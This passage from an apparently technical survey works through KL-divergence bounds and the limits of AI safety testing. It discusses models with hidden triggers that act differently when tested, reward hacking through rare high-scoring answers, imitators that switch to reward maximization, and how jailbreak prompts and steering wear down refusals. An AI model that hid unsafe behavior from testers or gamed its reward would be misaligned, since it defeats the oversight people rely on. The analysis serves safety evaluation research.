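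Real prompts also differ from one another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted English prompts from the WildChat collection by date, type of user and region. They compared the groups with MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 0 as two sets of text diverge. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and only 0.05 between regions. When they trained models on one user group's prompts and tested them on another's, the models lost an average of 88% of head-to-head comparisons to models trained on the second group's prompts. The comparisons measured the quality of answers, not their safety.

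None of these similarity scores is a density ratio. Two collections of prompts can look alike overall even if a small class of prompts is a thousand times more common in one than in the other, and the bounds depend on that class.

### An attacker as the extreme case

An attacker who knows the updated model's worst prompt, x*, can send it every time. Then ν puts all its probability on x*, and both W and 1 + χ² equal 1/μ(x*). The divergence bound becomes ε/μ(x*), the single-prompt limit from the previous section. The harm bound becomes sqrt(ε/(2μ(x*))), which is below 1 only if μ(x*) is greater than ε/2. With ε = 0.00038, that requires x* to make up at least one in about 5,200 test prompts, and almost no prompt longer than a greeting is that common.

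Attackers usually send only a small part of the traffic. Suppose one request in a thousand is x*, that x* has a probability of 10⁻⁸ in evaluation, and that all other requests follow μ. Then 1 + χ² is about 101, and with the same ε the harm bound is again 0.14. Bounding the two kinds of traffic separately gives a much tighter total of 0.015, because the attacks add at most 0.001 to mean harm and the rest adds at most sqrt(ε/2), or 0.014. But every attack could succeed without exceeding this bound, so it offers little reassurance if a single successful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, is enough to cause the harm.

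### Prompt shift and policy shift

Training from human feedback faces the same problem with its reward model, which learns from one set of prompts and answers and then has to score another. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. In their analysis, people label the reference model's answers to prompts from a labelling distribution, while the trained model answers prompts from the deployment distribution. The difference between the average learned reward and the average true reward in deployment is at most

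C · (root mean square error of the reward model on its training data)

where C = sqrt(1 + χ²), and χ² compares the two distributions of prompt-and-answer pairs. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz step again, with the reward model's error in place of the change in harm.

Tang and colleagues then show that C is at most C_prompt × C_pol. C_prompt is the root mean square of the density ratio between deployment and labelling prompts. C_pol measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the reference model's. It is the largest value, across all prompts, of the root mean square of q(y|x)/p(y|x) over the reference model's answers. A developer can reduce C_prompt by labelling more representative prompts, and C_pol by keeping the model closer to its reference or labelling newer answers.

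In the running example, with μ as the labelling distribution, C_prompt is about 10. On the rare class, if the relative probabilities within the harmful answers and within the harmless answers stay the same, the mean squared probability ratio is 0.90²/0.01 + 0.10²/0.99, or about 81, so C_pol is about 9. A reward model with a root mean square error of 0.01 in training could therefore be wrong by as much as 0.90 on average in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

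The same update has an averaged divergence of only 0.00038 nats. Because C_pol is a maximum over prompts, a class of prompts with a mass of 0.0001 determines it alone, so a small ε is no evidence that C_pol is small. The theorem also requires that the labelling data could contain every prompt and answer that occurs in deployment. The theorem limits the reward model's error, and a developer would need a further argument to derive a limit on harm from this.

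### What a tester cannot learn from outputs alone

The bounds above require knowing the density ratios. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how well a tester can estimate deployment risk without these ratios. The tester sees only the model's outputs and has no deployment data.

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger prompts, where the two models have no possible outputs in common. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε_trigger of evaluation prompts and at least a fraction δ_trigger of deployment prompts. Losses range from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in expected loss between trigger prompts and other prompts.

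The passive theorem concerns a tester who draws n independent prompts from μ. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate deployment risk, its expected error on at least one of the two models is no less than

(δ_trigger · L / 4) · (1 − ε_trigger)ⁿ

A test can tell the two models apart only if its prompt is a trigger, so the results of all n tests can match with probability at least (1 − ε_trigger)ⁿ. When they match, the tester can only guess between the models, whose deployment risks differ by at least δ_trigger · L. A guess is wrong half the time, and an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least half their difference.

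With the shares from the running example and L = 0.89, the true difference in risk is 0.089. The expected error is at least 0.020 after 1,000 test prompts, 0.008 after 10,000 and 0.001 after 30,000. The two models' outputs overlap on the rare class, contrary to the assumption, but the bound still holds. The proof uses the assumption only to cap how much one test can reveal, and overlapping outputs reveal less. The lack of deployment data matters far more, since a tester with 100 logged deployment prompts would expect ten of them to come from the rare class.

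The adaptive theorem lets the tester choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers. Srivastava picks the trigger set with a random hash function, so that any prompt the tester chooses is a trigger with probability ε_trigger. No strategy can then find a trigger in n tries with probability above n · ε_trigger, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

(ε_trigger · L / 4) · (1 − n · ε_trigger)

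This result is much weaker because the bound no longer contains δ_trigger. A randomly chosen trigger set is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. With the example's numbers, the bound is 0.00002 at 1,000 queries and zero at 10,000. The argument also holds only if deployment traffic is spread over many more prompts than the tester tries, since a tester who tried all the common ones would know the risk. So the theorem doesn't show that a skilled tester must miss a class of prompts that is common in deployment.

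Kaur gives a reason to expect more from skilled testers when triggers are not random. The evidence from a testing procedure depends on how much more often it finds harm in an unsafe model than in a safe one. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a testing campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds none in a given model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark, for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

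In Srivastava's third result, every input in deployment can be a trigger, yet a tester has almost no chance of finding one in any feasible number of queries. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if a secret function turns the second part into the first. Whoever controls deployment has a key that inverts the function, so they can make every input a trigger. The tester doesn't have the key and can't compute the function. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The result also fails if the tester gets even one logged deployment input, because that input would be a trigger the tester could replay.

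All three theorems concern models built to be hard to test, such as one that detects tests and behaves well during them. Srivastava notes that the theorems do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

### How many random prompts it takes to meet a rare class

A sample of n independent prompts misses a class of mass ε_trigger with probability (1 − ε_trigger)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n·ε_trigger). To keep the chance of missing it at or below η, it is therefore enough to have

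n ≥ ln(1/η) / ε_trigger

For a class with probability mass 0.0001 and a 95% chance of sampling it at least once, the rule gives 29,958 prompts. Kaur's exact calculation gives 29,956. Srivastava states the rule as a requirement, but the proof shows only that this many prompts are enough. For rare classes, the difference between the rule and the exact minimum is negligible.

The rule assumes independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur calculates that groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1.9, so the tester would need about 57,000 prompts instead of 30,000. Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not help the tester find a new class of prompts. Tang and colleagues similarly find that part of the error in estimates of average reward depends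 only on the number of prompts. For a fixed total number of answers, their bound is smallest with one answer per prompt.

A tester can also sample prompts from the class without noticing them. In the running example, 30,000 prompts include about three from the class, too few to stand out among the roughly 300 harmful answers that a harm rate of 0.01 produces anyway. The tester would have to compare the two models prompt by prompt, sampling enough answers to each prompt to see that three had changed.

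Test results are more informative for a model that almost never gives harmful answers, but the density ratio still matters. If 30,000 independent test prompts produce no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the harm rate in evaluation is below 0.0001. If the largest density ratio is 1,000, the harm rate in deployment could still be as high as 0.1.

### When the update changes the prompts

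In a conversation, the prompt for each turn is the whole history, including the model's earlier answers. An update that changes those answers also changes later prompts, so ν changes too. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) identified this problem in training for conversation, where developers often trained a new model on histories produced by the old one. It addressed the problem by generating new conversations with the current model during training.

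Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, bound how much the old and new models' conversation histories can differ at each turn. They measure the average change in the model's answers at each turn on the old model's histories. The total variation distance between the two models' histories at a given turn is at most the sum of the average changes at all earlier turns. By Pinsker's inequality, an averaged KL divergence of 0.01 nats per turn allows a total variation distance of up to 0.07 per turn, and so up to 0.71 after ten turns. Because an early change can affect every later turn, their bound on the total loss of reward grows with the square of the conversation's length. Actual losses can be much smaller than this upper limit.

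The chain rule gives a tighter limit if the histories come from the model placed first in the divergence. If users respond the same way to the same history whichever model they are talking to, their turns add nothing to the divergence, and ten model turns at 0.01 nats each add up to 0.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to about 0.22. Since D(x) places the updated model first, a developer who wants this limit has to use conversations generated with the updated model.

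Agents that use tools can drift further, because they also change their surroundings. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents that take up to 80 turns to fix a software bug. As the task went on, a model trained to imitate a stronger one encountered situations that differed more and more from the stronger model's. Both its own earlier text and the state of the code contributed to the difference.

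Replaying old conversations therefore tests an updated model on histories that it might not have produced. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the user's needs change, paired models that had opposite results on the same scenario, then gave one model the user messages from the other's conversation. This turned 45.8% of failures into passes and 54.2% of passes into failures. When models instead received user messages from their own earlier runs, only 3.6% of results changed.

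Fresh conversations with simulated users avoid this problem, but the simulator may not behave like real people. Wang and colleagues prove that a simulator's errors can also accumulate in proportion to the square of the conversation's length. They find that language models prompted to play users tended to accept wrong answers or give away the correct one too early.

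## Theory: adversarial prompts and unsafe reference models

Averaged divergence can be small even when a model changes a lot on rare prompts, but this doesn't imply that any particular model has a dangerous prompt. Some theorems prove that such prompts exist for models that meet certain assumptions. Other results show that if the reference model is unsafe, an updated model can stay close to it on every prompt and still be unsafe.

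### A prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. It scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness, and judges a model by the expected score of its next sentence. It then treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

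P(text) = α · P_bad(text) + (1 − α) · P_good(text)

Here P_bad is an ill-behaved component, P_good is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any prompt. Some such split always exists. For example, the worse sources of training data could define one component and the better sources the other.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the bad component's expected score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Second, the components must remain distinguishable, meaning that after the bad component has written a text of any length, the KL divergence of its next sentence from the good component's must exceed a fixed number k on average.

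A prompt changes the weights of the two components by Bayes' rule:

odds of bad after prompt s = [ α/(1 − α) ] · [ P_bad(s)/P_good(s) ]

This is just what happens when a mixture continues a text that one component was more likely to write. On average, each sentence typical of the bad component adds more than k nats to the logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 concludes that, for any δ > 0, some prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + δ, and that its length in sentences need be no more than

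(1/k) · (log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4)

Cutting α by a factor of a hundred therefore adds only a fixed amount to the prompt length. If α is zero, the theorem does not apply.

### Ninety-two tokens to even odds

Suppose the bad component has a weight of 0.0001 and each token of a prompt supplies 0.1 nats of evidence for it. The initial odds are 1 to 9,999, and log 9,999 is 9.21, so the odds become even after about 92 tokens. The bad component's weight rises abruptly, from about 1% after 46 tokens to 50% after 92 and 99% after 138. With tokens in place of sentences and δ = 0.1, the formula in Theorem 1 gives a higher figure of 129 tokens, because it requires the bad component to dominate rather than just reach even odds.

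An update can change α considerably without a large divergence. If it changes only α, the divergence between the new and old distributions over text is at most d(α_new ‖ α_old), the two-outcome divergence defined earlier. Raising α from 0.000001 to 0.0001 produces a divergence of at most 0.00036 nats, yet it shortens the prompt needed for even odds from 138 tokens to 92. By the chain rule, the averaged divergence ε is also within this bound if the test prompts are sampled from the updated model.

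Several common safeguards lengthen the adversarial prompt in the theorem, but the result still holds. If the developer samples n answers and returns the best one, the theorem's limit on prompt length rises by log(n)/k. In the example, a thousand samples add 69 tokens. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation raises the limit roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to supply more text. The results for safety instructions and conversations need extra assumptions about how much the evidence varies.

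Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable in place of the bad component. The copy's divergence from the original was about 20 nats per sentence, enough to overcome a weight of 0.0001 in one sentence. When the original was prompted with text from the copy, its behavior changed after roughly three sentences, close to the estimate from the fitted curve. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

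The same experiment on a model without safety training gave an evidence rate about five times lower. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would help an attacker. In the token example, cutting α from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a constant evidence rate doubles the prompt length from 46 tokens to 92. If the rate also rises fivefold, the length falls to 18 tokens.

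### Why preference training leaves harmful answers possible

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (the wording around it), and let an attacker change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that safety training leaves the harmful ones possible, and that rewording can move the model's answer probabilities a distance r towards harmful behavior.

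Suppose a harmful concept has n possible answers. The model's behavior is then a list of n probabilities, and an attack succeeds if the harmful answers' total reaches a small threshold. Su and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from the models that training could have produced. The attacker can find a successful prompt with probability at least

1 − c · [ 1 − Φ(a + r · sqrt(n − 1)) ]

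Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor c measures how much higher the density of trained models is in the safest region than it would be if training spread them evenly over all possible lists of probabilities.

If 100 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful and the threshold is 1%, a is about 28 and the term in square brackets is practically zero, because nearly all the ways to divide probability among the answers give the harmful ones more than 1% in total. But safety training is supposed to produce one of the rare exceptions. A model that almost always gives the same refusal lies in a region that an even scattering would practically never reach, so c can be large enough to make the bound useless. If the model gives that refusal however the prompt is worded, r is also zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attacks are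 unavoidable unless training falls well short of this.

Su and colleagues' point about the KL penalty is more direct. The answer distribution that maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence is

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(reward(x, y)/β)

The exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give remains possible, though some can become very unlikely. If the reference model gives harmful answers 90% of the time and their reward is 10β lower than that of the other answers, the optimal policy gives them 0.04% of the time.

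As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose using a safer reference model for harmful prompts. During training, the reference model receives each harmful prompt with an added request to follow ethical standards, while the model in training receives the original. They applied this to direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The average success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 42.0% with the standard method to 37.0% with theirs, and the score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Adding the request to every prompt made the model less safe than adding it only to harmful ones.

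### Do real models behave like mixtures?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the mixture account on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched one of five personas, such as a narcissist, and measured how often its next answer also matched. This probability followed an S-shaped curve over the number of examples, as Bayes' rule predicts. Their fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations shifted the curve as if it had changed the persona's initial weight.

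However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so a constant 0.1 nats per token is too simple. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a study of how models learn patterns from a prompt, gives the tipping point when evidence has diminishing returns:

n* = (L/k)^(1/(1 − s))

L is the logarithm of the initial odds against the bad component, k sets the strength of the evidence, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. With k = 0.1 and tokens as the unit, the results are:

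| s | Tokens to even odds, α = 0.0001 | Tokens to even odds, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 152 | 239 |
| 0.3 | 640 | 1,142 |
| 0.5 | 8,483 | 19,087 |

The required prompt length is always finite, and Wolf and colleagues note that their theorem can be adapted to evidence that weakens in this way. But diminishing returns make the practical limits on prompt length more important.

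*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to the fitted curves, tuning lowered the initial weight of harmful behavior, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behavior back. This supports the idea that safety training mostly changes α. Light fine-tuning also mainly changed the weights in small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Heavier fine-tuning changed the weights and made the models worse at predicting the suppressed kinds of text, so training can do more than reweight fixed components.

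The good fits don't prove that models are mixtures. Across seven instruction-tuned models, a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation fit Arora and colleagues' data about as well as the Bayesian curve did (average error 0.160, against 0.163). Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that a pretrained model has no known initial weights for personas, so researchers cannot compare its behavior with the exact Bayesian answer.

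The assumption that the bad component stays bad after every prompt is also open to doubt. If a model always returned to a refusal after harmful text, it would give continued harm zero probability, so no component with positive weight could keep producing it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' comparison of models that do and don't recover from a compliant opening is therefore directly relevant to whether the theorem applies. A real model never assigns exactly zero probability, but recovery could make the bad component's weight so small that no prompt of usable length would bring out its behavior.

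### Prompt limits and filters

If the evidence per token is constant, a limit on prompt length protects only a model with an extremely small α. A prompt of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each supplies 100 nats, so α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to keep the odds below even. With s = 0.5, the same prompt supplies only 3.2 nats, and a bad component that starts at 0.0001 reaches 0.24%. But the theorem only gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work, so a developer can't derive a safe length limit from it.

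Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns only the model's own answers, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a system with a filter outside the model. It still applies to choosing the best of n samples, because the system must return one of them even if all are bad. A filter that can withhold every answer avoids this problem, but it has to recognize the bad ones.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that filtering out harmful prompts or answers is sometimes computationally infeasible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they construct models for which a prompt filter cannot distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. They also describe a setting in which even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot identify harmful answers. They acknowledge that the models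 are contrived and note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to judge from the text, so the result for answers matters only when harm is hard to judge.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested a range of current models in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* and found that giving filters more queries lowered the rate of harmful answers until it leveled off above zero. They scored harm by keywords, which can miss harmful text and flag harmless text, so scoring errors may account for some of the remaining rate.

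*Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for testing groups of AI agents over long periods, concludes from this kind of work that training and filtering make attacks harder but cannot guarantee safety on their own. It summarizes Wolf and colleagues' theorem as covering any behavior with positive probability, leaving out the important requirement that the components stay distinguishable. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves impossibility theorems for programs that alter prompts before they reach a model, and compares them with a survey of how three models respond to indirect and authoritative requests. For GPT-5-Mini, the survey found no responses above the chosen threshold for unsafe behavior, so none of the theorems applied. The survey covered only two features of prompts, so GPT-5-Mini may still respond unsafely to other prompts, but the theorems can't show that it does.

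### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A developer who could limit the divergence in every context would no longer have to worry about rare prompts hidden in an average. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study a limit of this kind for a model trained to maximize reward:

max over observations of E_{actions∼q} log [ q(actions | observations) / p(actions | observations) ]

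The observations are everything the model receives from outside, including users' messages. The reference p is a model trained to imitate people the developer trusts to avoid some bad outcome. This training makes the trusted people's behavior diverge little from the imitator's. The KL penalty then makes the updated model's behavior diverge little from the imitator's. Neither ensures that the updated model behaves like the trusted people.

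Two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third without any limit on their divergence from each other, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with two possible outcomes, taking an action or not taking it. The trusted person never takes the action, while the imitator and the updated model both take it with probability 0.005. The person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.005 nats, and the updated model's divergence from the imitator is zero. But the updated model's divergence from the person is infinite, because the model sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

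The counterexample alone does not allow a large rise in harm, because the updated model and the person differ by only 0.005 in the probability of the action. Total variation distance, unlike KL divergence, satisfies the triangle inequality, so if both divergences from the imitator are at most 0.01 nats in some context, the updated model and the person can differ by at most 0.14 in the probability of any action there. This limit depends on the imitator being accurate in that context, and training makes it accurate only in situations like those in its data.

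Theorem 1 of the paper concerns situations unlike any in the data. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. An instruction can be added to any of these programs to make it start maximizing reward once some event first occurs. Until then, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data from before the event can favor one over the other. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

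After the event, the imitator assigns at least that fraction of its prediction to reward-maximizing behavior, even if the trusted person would never behave that way. The updated model can switch to this behavior completely, and its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime will be at most Δ · log 2 nats. If Δ were 100 bits, the total would be 69 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. A cap on max-divergence, a stricter measure covered later, would have the same weakness because it is also measured relative to the imitator.

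More training data makes simple events less likely to be new, but it helps very slowly because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. No computer can run the theorem's ideal imitator, and the danger depends on the assumption that near-maximal reward comes only from unsafe behavior. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists within the KL limit, not that training would find it.

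### Silence within a fixed KL budget

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it according to how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, played the student and also served as the reference. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the teacher model's design kept its total divergence within a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

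With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so mutual silence reliably produced that score. Switching to silence used much of the budget, but staying silent added little KL divergence because the reference model was also likely to stay silent once silence had begun. With 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the reference model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

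Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The per-token average was therefore a misleading measure of how much the behavior had changed. Cohen and colleagues also argue that fewer than one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) would have a teacher who kept answering with silence. If so, the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats away from the people in the training data even when it was within 10 nats of the model imitating them.

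These budgets are large. Pinsker's inequality allows any change at 2 nats, so the experiment is weak evidence about an update with a total divergence of 0.01 nats. The silence was also harmless, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm the part of the theory that relates simplicity to reward. It does show that training can find a simple behavior that the reference model rarely starts but readily continues.

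Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It uses a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true model, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and it might often ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

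### Rare answers instead of rare prompts

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed scores, described earlier, holds even with a single prompt. In the proof, raising the total probability of answers that score above a high threshold t to b/t increases the mean score by at least about b, while the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer scoring above t with probability t^(−3). With t = 1,000 and b = 1, the update raises the mean score by at least about 1, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.013 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and b = 10, it raises the mean by at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.00029 nats. The high-scoring answers then occur once in 100,000 samples, so a test with a few answers per prompt would almost certainly miss them.

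Checking more prompts would not help, because the divergence could be this small on every prompt. The change here is concentrated on rare answers, whereas in the earlier examples it was concentrated on rare prompts. If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, the measured reward can grow without limit while the answers become no more useful.

Kwa and colleagues note that such policies are only one family of high-scoring solutions, and training may not find them. Capping the reward removes the effect but can create a different problem if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to avoid a loss far beyond the cap. KL regularization works better when reward errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality. Weakening the penalty can then raise true quality without limit. However, Kwa and colleagues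 think real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

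## Experiments: small divergence on ordinary prompts, large changes on harmful ones

Mathematically, a model can stay close to its reference on most prompts and change a great deal on a few. Few experiments directly test whether real models do this. Most measure divergence on one set of prompts and behavior on another, or measure divergence at only one position in the answer.

### Steering that spares ordinary questions

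Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes, which pushes its answers towards a behavior such as refusal. It takes little compute and needs no retraining, but it tends to make ordinary answers worse. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried to keep steering's effect on attacks while removing its effect on other prompts.

KL-then-steer trains the model before steering it. At most training steps, it adds a randomly chosen vector to the activations and minimizes KL(steered model ‖ original model) for the next-token predictions. The updated model is the first argument, as in D(x). The training text is 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. The training vectors contrast concepts such as crime with harmless ones such as tennis. The safety tests use a different steering vector, built from refusals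 and compliant answers to harmful requests.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still changed the model's answers to jailbreak prompts after this training, even though the training could have taught it to ignore steering on every prompt. They attribute this to jailbreak prompts lying outside the distribution of the training questions, where the training did not penalize changes.

The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten jailbreak formats and a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant answer. MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 conversational questions, measured the quality of responses to ordinary prompts.

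| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilling attacks | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL training | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| After KL training | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL training | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At strength 0.5, KL training cut the loss of quality from 0.48 points to 0.20, and steering still reduced jailbreaks, but only by 2.7 points. The test had very roughly 900 to 1,800 prompts, so chance could account for much of that reduction. At strength 0.75, steering stopped 8 of the 45 successful prefilling attacks, but it also lowered quality on ordinary prompts by 1.46 points. The paper's headline result, a 44% cut in jailbreaks, comes from combining the method with preference training.

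In a second test on the same model, Stickland and colleagues found a clearer separation when they steered it against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, steering reduced how often the model chose the user's suggested answer from 68% to 35% and raised its accuracy from 28% to 41%. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.63 to 6.61. Steering had a similar effect on the original model, which had no KL training. That model chose the suggested answer 41% of the time, down from 71%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.53 to 6.45, so most of the separation came from the steering vector.

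Stickland and colleagues trained the model to reduce the divergence but evaluated the result with attack rates and quality scores, so the size of the remaining divergence on either kind of prompt is unknown. Quality scores are a poor substitute for measuring it, because a model can word its answers quite differently and still get the same score.

In these tests, behavior on unusual prompts improved, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment with neurons. But a model can also lose its refusals while its divergence on harmless prompts stays low.

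### Steering for helpfulness that weakens refusals

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied how a developer can accidentally weaken a model's safety by steering it for an innocent reason. They built one steering vector to make models more compliant, using 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca instruction set, and another to make models answer in JSON.

Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B-it and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also raised the share of HarmBench requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%, with no attempt to disguise the requests. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety, yet it raised that share from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

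Steering also made attacks more effective. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 95% with compliance steering, and 88.75% with JSON steering.

Xiong and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the original and steered models at each token to find where the answers changed. They used 125 HarmBench requests as harmful prompts, with harmful answers written by another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and took benign prompts from Alpaca. The divergence peaked in the first few tokens, most strongly on harmful prompts, and then leveled off. They do not state which model comes first in the KL divergence. Because Mistral wrote the harmful answers, the token divergences do not add up to D(x).

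This steering also changed the models' behavior on ordinary prompts. If the measured refusal rates are the models' true averages under random sampling, the two-outcome bound gives a minimum for the averaged divergence over whole answers. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.16 nats on those requests. A developer who checked whole answers to them could have noticed a change, although it would have looked like the intended improvement.

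For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the drop in refusals of harmless prompts implies a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats on those prompts, while the rise in harmful answers on HarmBench implies at least 0.85 nats. The actual divergence on harmless prompts could be much larger than 0.02 nats.

Xiong and colleagues also built a compliance vector from 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, pairing the harmful ones with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 1% of harmless requests, compared with 0% for the original compliance vector. It answered 5% of HarmBench requests harmfully, while the original vector led to 36% in the same comparison. Refusal rates on harmless prompts were therefore nearly the same for both vectors, although the rates of harmful answers differed by a factor of about seven.

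The measured safety loss depends partly on which automatic judge scores the responses. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance steering cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to another. Refusals fell by both measures, but the estimates of how safe the original model was differ widely.

### Mean and maximum on the same prompts

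Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, reports the median, 95th percentile and maximum divergence as well as the mean. The interventions steer at most eight places inside a model, and Zhang uses three methods to choose them. Driver-OMP adds places one at a time to reduce the remaining error, Coverage-Driver favors places that work across many prompts, and Top-k takes those with the strongest estimated effect.

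Zhang measured side effects on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The measure is KL(original ‖ steered) for the next token at the end of the prompt, so the reference model comes first and the rest of the answer does not count. Eight repetitions with different random seeds gave 256 measurements per method, in nats:

| Aim and selection method | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum | Maximum ÷ mean |
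|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Driver-OMP | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 | 0.041 | 38 |
| Refusal, Coverage-Driver | 0.0087 | 0.0021 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 20 |
| Sentiment, Driver-OMP | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 5 |
| Humanities answers, Driver-OMP | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.35 | 15.6 | 31 |
| Humanities answers, Coverage-Driver | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 9 |
| Science answers, Driver-OMP | 0.58 | 0.052 | 3.09 | 17.7 | 30 |

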